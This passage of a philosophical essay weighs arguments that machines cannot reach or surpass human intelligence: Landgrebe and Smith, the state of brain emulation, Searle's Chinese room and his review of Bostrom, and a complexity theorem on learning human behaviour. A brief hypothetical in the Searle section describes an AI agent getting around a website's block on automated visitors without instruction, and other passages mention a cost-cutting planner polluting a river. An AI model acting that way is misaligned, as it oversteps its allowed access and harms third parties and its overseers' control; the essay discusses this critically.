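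Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith are the best-known recent critics of the idea that a machine could match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that physicalists build on Deutsch's principle:

1. The human brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns the present state of a closed system into its state a time t later. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the system's parts and their interactions.
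3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.
4. So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could do the same calculation to any chosen precision, but this is not possible in practice. Describing the joint state of n particles that can each be in two states takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument is about whether the laws of physics forbid simulating a brain. A working simulation would have to use a much coarser description.

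Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, although no known natural process violates it. Their better reply is that the argument assumes we have the Hamiltonian and the starting state. Getting these for a brain would mean measuring about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them, which no one will ever do. But the exact state of those particles changes all the time without changing how intelligent the person is, so a simulation shouldn't need it.

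They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory, and would not help predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows a single trajectory and does not predict its environment perfectly, so a simulation would only need to cope as well as the brain it copied.

### Landgrebe and Smith's own argument

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which had a second edition in 2025. Together with the 2026 essay, it comes to this:

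1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. So a computer can reproduce what a system does only if an adequate model of that system is available.
3. Nobody can obtain adequate models of complex systems.
4. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
5. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.
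6. The only way to engineer a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the system that produces human intelligence.
7. So no machine will ever be as intelligent as a person.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that we cannot obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to simulate a brain. They are strict materialists, and their argument does not require anything supernatural in the mind. Unlike Penrose, they don't say that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them.

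They call a system complex when its parts and boundaries change over time, its behaviour depends on context, several physical forces act in it at once, and a flow of energy keeps it away from equilibrium. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clocks and working nuclear reactors, whose behaviour engineers can predict from explicit equations.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. That description makes step 3 true almost by definition, so the argument depends entirely on step 4. Step 4 requires showing that the abilities we call intelligence, and not just the flow of blood through the brain, cannot be modelled that well.

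### Averages that describe almost nobody

Landgrebe and Smith's most mathematical argument is that human minds and their surroundings are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases together. The sequence 4x(1 − x) is ergodic, which is why nearly every run of it looks typical.

They borrow an illustration from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once ends up with $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90, whichever comes first. That is a loss of about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

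If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth is expected to reach about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the growing average, so it is almost useless for predicting your own result.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training makes a network's average error small on its examples, but this guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any earlier distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

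The gamble is a poor example of something a computer can't model, because a program of a few lines can simulate it, including the ruin of nearly every player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say it doesn't carry over to real complex systems. The obstacle to modelling real systems would therefore be that their rules also keep changing, rather than non-ergodicity itself.

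Landgrebe and Smith are right that machine learning offers no guarantee outside its training distribution, but people have no such guarantee either, and a network may still do well without one. They discount high test scores because test questions often leak into training data, and they predict that models will fail on sequences of symbols missing from that data. But in November 2026 an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which no one's training data contained. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a playground or a negotiation. That answer would defend their claim about open environments, but not their prediction about unfamiliar sequences.

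### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Even if no mathematics known today can model complex systems, it doesn't follow that no mathematics ever could. The book makes the stronger claim, that a solution is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". Turing's halting proof establishes that kind of impossibility by deriving a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive none from the existence of an intelligent machine. They describe how existing methods fail, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against hoping for a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that before Newton and Leibniz, physicists could have said the same about calculus.

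Landgrebe and Smith also compare an intelligent machine to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, whereas people are physical systems that are intelligent without breaking any.

Their 2026 essay is more careful in places, saying that simulation may be possible in principle while the models remain unobtainable in practice. This largely concedes Rapaport's point. A practical obstacle can still last forever, as with the 10²⁶ particles, but how long this one lasts depends on how good a model has to be, which mathematics alone can't settle.

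Rapaport thinks the book sets the standard far too high. The book says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and it makes more sense to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a hot-air balloonist would only be distracted by knowing where each atom of the gas is.

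Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never demanded perfection. In their view, nobody knows how to emulate, exactly or roughly, even a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. This position is more reasonable than the one Rapaport attacked, but it is hard to reconcile with the book's remark about inexact predictions. It is also a claim about current engineering, so new results could overturn it.

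### Coping without a model

The philosopher Jonathan Simon questions what it means to cope with a complex world. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather or the stock market, people don't cope, since hurricanes and crashes regularly surprise them. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, people do cope, but then a machine might cope in the same way. Imperfect computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

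Coping often doesn't require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that nobody could have forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Most of what people do in a changing world involves the same kind of feedback. A cyclist leans when a gust of wind comes, without calculating it in advance.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Simon was refuting an argument they had never made, and that their case rests on what kind of system the mind is. However, their 2026 essay describes its central argument as being about the models needed for cognitive behaviour in open-ended environments, which sounds very much like what Simon was attacking. They also say that the brain can respond adequately to such environments "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a childhood have prepared the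 brain. Training might do the same for a machine, and this can be tested.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from producing another of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. A close copy may matter to someone who hopes to live on as an upload. An engineer who wants human-level intelligence needs only another system with that level of intelligence, so the model can diverge from any actual person without failing.

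### From "no full model of the brain" to "no machine of equal ability"

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the brain and no one ever produces an adequate model of it, their conclusion about machines still depends on the weakest step in the argument, step 6, that emulation is the only way.

People often build things that they can't fully model. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines among the systems whose physics can't be completely analyzed, yet engineers have been building them for three centuries. Evolution produced brains without any model, and people train neural networks without a theory of the task.

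Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fruit fly body controlled by an artificial neural network. The researchers trained the network on recordings of how real flies walk and fly, and the virtual fly now does both along complicated paths and uses its eyes to steer. Because it learned from this behaviour, the network reproduces some of what a fly's brain does without being a copy of one. The example is limited to a fly's movement, but it shows that a system can have an ability without modelling the organ that normally provides it.

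Landgrebe and Smith would say that the trained network is itself a model of behaviour, if not of the brain, and that human behaviour is too varied for anyone to collect enough examples. In their 2026 essay they also argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because brain disease and intoxicating drugs do great damage to thought while disturbing only part of the brain's working. This shows that a brain needs its parts to work properly, but not that every intelligent system needs those parts, just as a petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails but an electric car doesn't have one.

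To repair the step, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something that intelligence requires and only a system as complex as an organism can supply. Simon doubts that complexity would distinguish machines from organisms even then. A neural network in training has several of the features they list for complex systems, since its parameters keep changing and it can get stuck in one region of the possibilities. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this makes it a complex system, because it runs on a computer, which is a logic system. But a logic system at one level can behave in complicated and unpredictable ways at another, as the sequence produced by iterating 4x(1 − x) does.

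So their argument casts doubt on the simulation thesis, and therefore on reaching human-level AI through brain emulation. It casts much less doubt on the performance thesis.

### How far brain emulation has got

Researchers are still finding out how much of a brain they can model. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They count a program as an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

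An emulation needs a map of which neurons connect to which, and recordings of how the neurons behave. The table gives the position Zanichelli and colleagues describe, with approximate neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 50% | Complete for about ten worms |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
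| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | A million neurons, about 1% | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The usual method for recording large numbers of neurons takes between 1 and 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every impulse, and sessions last only minutes or hours. In the human sample, researchers identified about 16,000 cells but had fully checked the tracing of only 104.

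Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping a human brain at that price would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 trillion gigabytes before compression. Scanning preserved tissue is possible, though slow and expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues are more pessimistic about recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain, because this runs into physical limits. For large brains, they expect that researchers will have to infer what neurons do from their appearance and the molecules they contain. Researchers would first have to learn how to do this in small animals, and nobody can do it reliably yet.

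The roundworm shows how hard it is to simulate a brain. Scientists published its wiring in 1986. An anonymous reviewer of Landgrebe and Smith's book, in *Your Book Review* (2023), cited the fact that we still can't model the worm's behaviour as a reason to take their argument seriously. Programs that combine the worm's neurons, body and surroundings now reproduce only some of its basic behaviour. One difficulty is that a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is, or how chemicals that spread between neurons change what the circuit does. No one knows which of these details an emulation needs. The argument from noise would rule out only details below a certain size, so it doesn't settle which larger ones matter.

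In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000, and uses it to move the body. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

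*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sends commands like "go forward" or "turn left" to a ready-made controller that moves the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and the model includes none of them. A short script with rules to clean off dust, eat sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The brain model is more impressive on its own, since it had already predicted, from little more than the wiring, which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches. But the video can't show how much of the fly's behaviour comes from its brain. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

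Models of human brains are far coarser. In November 2026 an international team published "digital twins" of 6,986 people's brains (张, 2026, *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*). Each twin consists of 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted it until its simulated scan resembled the person's real scan at rest. The twins of healthy people differ in revealing ways from those of people with dementia, but they can't think or remember anything, because each region merges millions of neurons. The team hasn't yet tested whether the twins predict how a person's brain will change.

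A planned Stanford project would train a digital twin of the human brain on five years of new data, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether networks trained to predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The simulation thesis depends less on understanding than on whether the predictions hold in situations the training data didn't cover. Chalmers's emulation argument allows centuries for this work, and nothing found so far rules out success in that time. But the field can't yet emulate a worm, so it is unlikely to produce the first human-level machine.

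## Searle's argument that computers have no intelligence of their own

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that a program that simulated a whole human brain, and could hold a conversation as well as the original person, still wouldn't understand a word. His argument, unlike those of Dreyfus or of Landgrebe and Smith, didn't depend on computers failing to do anything. Yet in 2014 he used it to conclude that we don't need to worry about superintelligent computers turning on us.

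### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story, by using a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

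Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which only uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle's test was to imagine doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese, and the rules tell him which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that one pile is a script, another is a story, and the new sheets are questions. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers match a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese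 either.

Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 Soviet story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

Behind Searle's thought experiment is a more general argument, which Times Higher Education's *Output* summarizes:

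1. Programs consist of syntax, meaning formal rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have semantic content, meaning that thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs are not minds.

If this is right, the computation thesis is false, because it implies that running the right program is enough for thought. Searle's targets included Newell and Simon, who claimed that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do. The argument also applies to neural networks, because a clerk could carry out their steps by hand.

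Searle accepted that machines can think and denied only that running a program is enough for thought. He wrote that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too, perhaps with a quite different chemistry.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that all three premises are false in the sense the argument needs. Chalmers shows the trouble with the first premise in a parody, which argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The text of a recipe isn't crumbly, but a cook who follows it does something physical with flour and butter. Similarly, a program on paper is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical system in which each state causes the next.

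Searle allowed that a running program has the power "to produce the next state of the formalism", but he thought it had no other causal powers of its own and that this one was too little for understanding. He may be right, but this power is all a machine needs to act intelligently, provided that someone connects some of its states to a screen or a motor.

### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

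According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that a stomach also processes information in some sense, so by the same reasoning it would understand things.

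The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosopher David Cole's good answer to Searle's claim that he could memorize the whole program and still not understand Chinese. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will express whatever memories and opinions the program supplies, not Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands this conversation, it is a second person whose mind runs on Searle's brain, much as two characters in a video game can run on one console. Searle's own ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show whether anyone understands it, and his argument needs to show that no one does.

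The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the work look much easier than it would be. A language model with 100 billion weights typically performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years per word. Searle could fairly reply that speed makes no difference in principle. But his argument relies on the intuition that no understanding is present, and intuitions about a process this large are weak evidence.

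According to the robot reply, a computer in a robot body could connect its symbols to the world, for example its symbol for hamburgers to actual hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are still only shapes. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim that handling symbols is enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He was right about that, but it matters little to engineers, because they can add a camera.

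The brain-simulator reply is closest to Chalmers's emulation argument. It supposes that a program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by opening and closing valves on water pipes until the right answers come out. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding. He wrote that we should no more expect a simulation of understanding to understand than a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood.

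But some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, but a valid proof printed by a simulated mathematician is as good as any other. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is more like the rain or the proof. Good and Bostrom defined intelligence by what a machine can do, so intelligence in their sense is like the proof.

In all these cases Searle assumes that the machine performs perfectly. The man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, and so do the water pipes. Searle grants the simulation thesis for the sake of argument, so his thought experiment can't show that computers will perform worse than people.

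### Does a machine compute only because people say so?

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much by allowing that computers follow formal rules at all. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, sets out a separate argument from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*:

1. Turing defined computation in terms of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
2. Nobody who opens up a computer will find any 0s and 1s, only physical states, such as voltages, that people treat as 0s and 1s.
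3. So being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A thing is a symbol only relative to somebody who treats it as one.
4. So whether something computes is also relative to an observer.
5. So nobody could discover that the brain is, in itself, a digital computer.

As Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle contrasted "observer-relative" things like money and marriage, which depend on people's attitudes, with mountains and molecules, which don't. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes a passage in which Searle uses the example of a pocket calculator. A person who adds 2 and 2 really computes, while the calculator goes through a series of electrical changes that its user interprets as addition.

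This goes further than the Chinese room, which Searle used to argue that computation isn't enough for a mind. Here he argues that the claim "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear meaning, so it isn't even false. He also argued that if interpretation is all it takes for something to compute, practically everything computes, which is the same problem as the bucket of water.

A small circuit shows what is right about this and what isn't. It has two inputs and one output, and each can be at a high or a low voltage:

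| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Low |
| Low | Low | Low |

If "high" means 1 and "low" means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If the labels are reversed, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The wiring doesn't determine which reading is correct. But no choice of labels will make the circuit compute "exactly one input is 1", because that requires two of the four rows to have one output and two to have the other. In this circuit, one row differs from the other three. The circuit's causal structure therefore limits which computations anyone can say it performs.

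The limits are much stricter for a large program. A bucket of water may happen to pass through a series of states that somebody could label as the steps of a chess program. But to run the program, it would also have to respond correctly to every move the opponent might have made but didn't.

Searle accepted that not every circuit can serve as an and-gate, but he thought observer-relativity was the deeper problem. Preston partly agrees, since somebody has to assign 0 and 1 to the voltages and either assignment would work. But he argues that once the designers have chosen, it is an objective fact that the device is a computer, just as it is an objective fact that a banknote is money. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues similarly in a letter to The New York Review of Books that whether something is food depends partly on who is eating it, but that sand is never food.

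Even if Searle is right that machines compute only relative to us, that makes no difference to what they do. A motor connected to the circuit's output will turn when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the voltages. Changes in the circuit's electronic states move the motor, and Searle himself said that such changes in a computer are real and independent of any observer.

### Searle's review of Bostrom's book

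Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014, together with a book by Floridi. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), that quotes his main passages about Bostrom. Searle's argument there is roughly this:

1. A computer's computations, and any intelligence people see in them, are observer-relative. Apart from observers, there are only electrical changes.
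2. Real beliefs, desires and motives require consciousness.
3. Computers aren't conscious, and running a program doesn't make them so.
4. So a superintelligent computer would have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".
5. For a maliciously motivated machine to be a threat, its malicious motives have to be real.
6. So superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger.

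Searle likewise argued that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of the board or anything else. He granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying aeroplanes. He could easily imagine people programming robots to kill everyone in sight, and objected only to the idea of computers setting out to do it on their own.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what a machine is, and step 6 is about what will happen to us. Step 5 is supposed to connect them, but it covers only harm that comes from malice. If step 6 means that no computer will ever kill people out of real hatred or ambition, it follows from the earlier steps, but computers could still kill people without either motive. Step 6 doesn't follow if it is a prediction about behaviour, namely that computers won't kill large numbers of people unless somebody intends it.

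Searle's killer robots illustrate the gap, because they also have no motives and still kill people. Unlike Bostrom's machines, they kill because somebody intended them to, but that difference affects who is to blame and not how many people die. Software also sometimes causes harm that nobody intended, and it needs no malice to do so. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its trading programs.

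Bostrom had already addressed the point. His definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious, and a footnote says that it could have "true intentionality", *pace* Searle, but that this seems irrelevant to the book. Searle's review mentions neither passage. Bostrom was mainly worried about a machine that is very good at planning and pursues a badly chosen goal by means that nobody foresaw. Suppose a program's only instruction is to cut a factory's costs. If dumping waste in a nearby river is cheapest, a good enough planner will find that out. People disagree about how likely this kind of failure is on a catastrophic scale, but Searle's argument doesn't help settle this, because a planner can cause harm without malice.

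Searle's review also leaves open the possibility that a machine could be dangerous in his own sense. He compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart, which has to pump but doesn't have to be made of muscle. An artificial brain would have to produce consciousness, but he allowed that it might do so with materials quite different from the brain's. Such a machine could presumably have real motives, including bad ones.

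O'Gorman objects in The Hedgehog Review that even an artificial heart copies only part of what a heart does, since it may not, for example, skip a beat in a moment of terror. Surgeons are satisfied with it because they want it to pump. Likewise, the powers an artificial brain has to copy depend on what people want it for. Someone who wants a friend may well insist on consciousness, but for superintelligence the power that matters is the brain's control of behaviour.

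### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

The computer scientist Hibbard (2014) disagreed with Searle in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. Google, for example, made great efforts to design safety into its self-driving cars because of how the cars might behave, not because they might feel hostile to pedestrians. One danger Hibbard lists is a machine that needs people's approval and modifies people to get it.

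Hibbard is right about the danger but a little unfair to Searle. He quotes Searle as saying that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant", but Searle is discussing how to build an artificial brain, where the whole aim is to get the inner processes right.

Chalmers avoided the dispute by stipulating that intelligence is defined by outputs. Because this is a stipulation, Searle can only object that the word "intelligence" is misleading, and using another word wouldn't affect Chalmers's argument.

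Measuring intelligence by behaviour does have odd consequences. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks each one up. Judged by its outputs, the machine is as intelligent as a person, though few people would call it intelligent. But if a person might say any of 10,000 things at each of ten turns, there are 10⁴⁰ possible conversations, so no one will ever build the machine. Any real system that does as well has to work out its answers in a way that needs far less storage. In practice, testers also see only some of a machine's outputs. How it behaves in other situations may depend on how it works inside, so its inner workings still matter to engineers even if they measure intelligence by behaviour.

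Several people who doubt, as Searle does, that computers can have minds are less confident than he is about the consequences. Floridi wrote in reply to the review that digital systems can't think or know, and are no cleverer than a toaster, but outperform us in more and more tasks. Bishop sees strong grounds for believing that computers will never match all human cognitive faculties, but thinks these limited machines may still threaten humanity's existence.

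Bringsjord, who puts human minds in a higher class than any computer, also rejected Searle's conclusions. The publication list of Bringsjord's laboratory (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a three-page "refutation" from 2015 of what Searle wrote about malicious machines and information. The title of another 2015 paper on the list says the symbol grounding problem "remains unsolved". So Bringsjord did not reject Searle's conclusions out of a belief that researchers had already given computers' symbols a meaning.

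*What your computer still can't know* (Pietarinen, 2016) defends Searle against Bringsjord. On this account, information is a property of signs linked to minds that interpret them, and a Turing machine can't compute "consequential information" unless it is linked with observations of the machine's output. If that is correct, the orders from Knight Capital's programs carried no information of their own, but the trades still went through and the firm still lost money. Pietarinen's claim may support Searle's view of information, but it doesn't show that step 6 follows from step 4.

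### Does predicting a machine require real motives?

Another defense of Searle is that if a computer has no real goals, Bostrom may have no basis for using a superintelligence's goals to predict what it would do. Searle pointed out in 1980 that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that nothing about doors follows from this figure of speech.

But people can predict very well using figures of speech like this. Anyone who leaves a queen undefended against Deep Blue can expect to lose it, "because the machine wants to win". The prediction is correct because Deep Blue searches for moves that lead to winning positions, so its moves are much like those of a player who wants to win. MIRI similarly points out that hikers can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious.

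These predictions become less reliable further from the task. A person who wants to win at chess may also practise, sulk or cheat, but Deep Blue did none of these things. Similarly, a machine that acts as if it wanted something in one situation may act quite differently in the next. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine has the rest of a human psychology, but it also makes the machine harder to predict, which is not reassuring.

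Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect figures from public websites, and one of them blocks automated visitors. The agent finds a way around the block and carries on, although nobody told it to or expected it to. When the company notices, it cuts off the agent's internet access.

Searle would have said that the agent didn't want to get past the block, because it didn't want anything. Others might say that it had a goal, at least in the sense that Deep Blue had one. On either view, the website has to deal with the same visits, and cutting off internet access is a sensible precaution. Searle's defenders could point out that people gave the agent its task and its internet connection, so it wasn't acting "all by itself". That is true, but those people didn't intend it to get around the block.

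If Searle is right about minds, a superintelligent computer would have no experiences, so no one could wrong it by switching it off, and people would bear any blame for what it did.

Searle's view might also limit what computers can do if some abilities require consciousness. MIRI concedes that nobody can yet rule this out for abilities such as planning or understanding other minds. If those abilities do require consciousness, a computer that could never be conscious would be worse at them than people, and perhaps could not be superintelligent. But Searle gave no evidence that any ability requires consciousness. The Chinese room doesn't provide any, because the person in it answers every question as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese.

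## Whether a computational mind would be enough for superintelligence

Most of the critics discussed so far deny that thinking is computation. If they are wrong, some program does what a human mind does, but superintelligence would also require that people can find that program, or another as capable, and that minds much better than ours are possible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is computation but argues that nobody can find the program in practice. The physicist David Deutsch also accepts that minds compute, but thinks no mind could differ from ours except in speed and memory.

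### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". To show that human-like AI is out of reach in practice, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect error-free samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and can use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented. The task is to produce a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves roughly as people do.

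"Roughly" sets a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a person might show any of 100 of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random will be right 10% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. A margin of 1/n² is enough, where n is the number of symbols needed to describe the situation, so with 100 symbols the program would need to be right 10.01% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time either, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly.

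Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem "AI-by-Learning". Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that it is intractable.

### What "intractable" means

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. The table compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

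| Size of problem (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer helps little with the second method. One a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten symbols longer in the same time.

The theorem establishes a kind of intractability called NP-hardness. Anyone with a fast method for an NP-hard problem could use it to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which is roughly the claim that P ≠ NP.

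The difficulty is in finding the program, not in running it. Similarly, anyone who knows a safe's combination can open it in seconds, but finding the combination by trial and error may take years. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume people's abilities need only a realistic amount of time and resources, and the theorem is compatible with that assumption.

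### How the proof goes

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive as many strings of 0s and 1s as you like, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program, below a certain length, predicts every label correctly.
- No program below that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

You have to say which. This can be hard even though the two cases are very different. Suppose each label is one digit of a message encrypted with a good cipher. A short program that contains the key gets every label right, but to anyone without the key, the labels look like coin tosses. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

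Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give them to M.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, the best one will score about 50%.
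5. The score therefore reveals which case is true, so M provides a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M can't exist.

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They argue that building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because quickly building and joining all the parts would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

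### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. Ingenia needed a method that learns human behaviour, but the method in the proof receives strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on ciphers.

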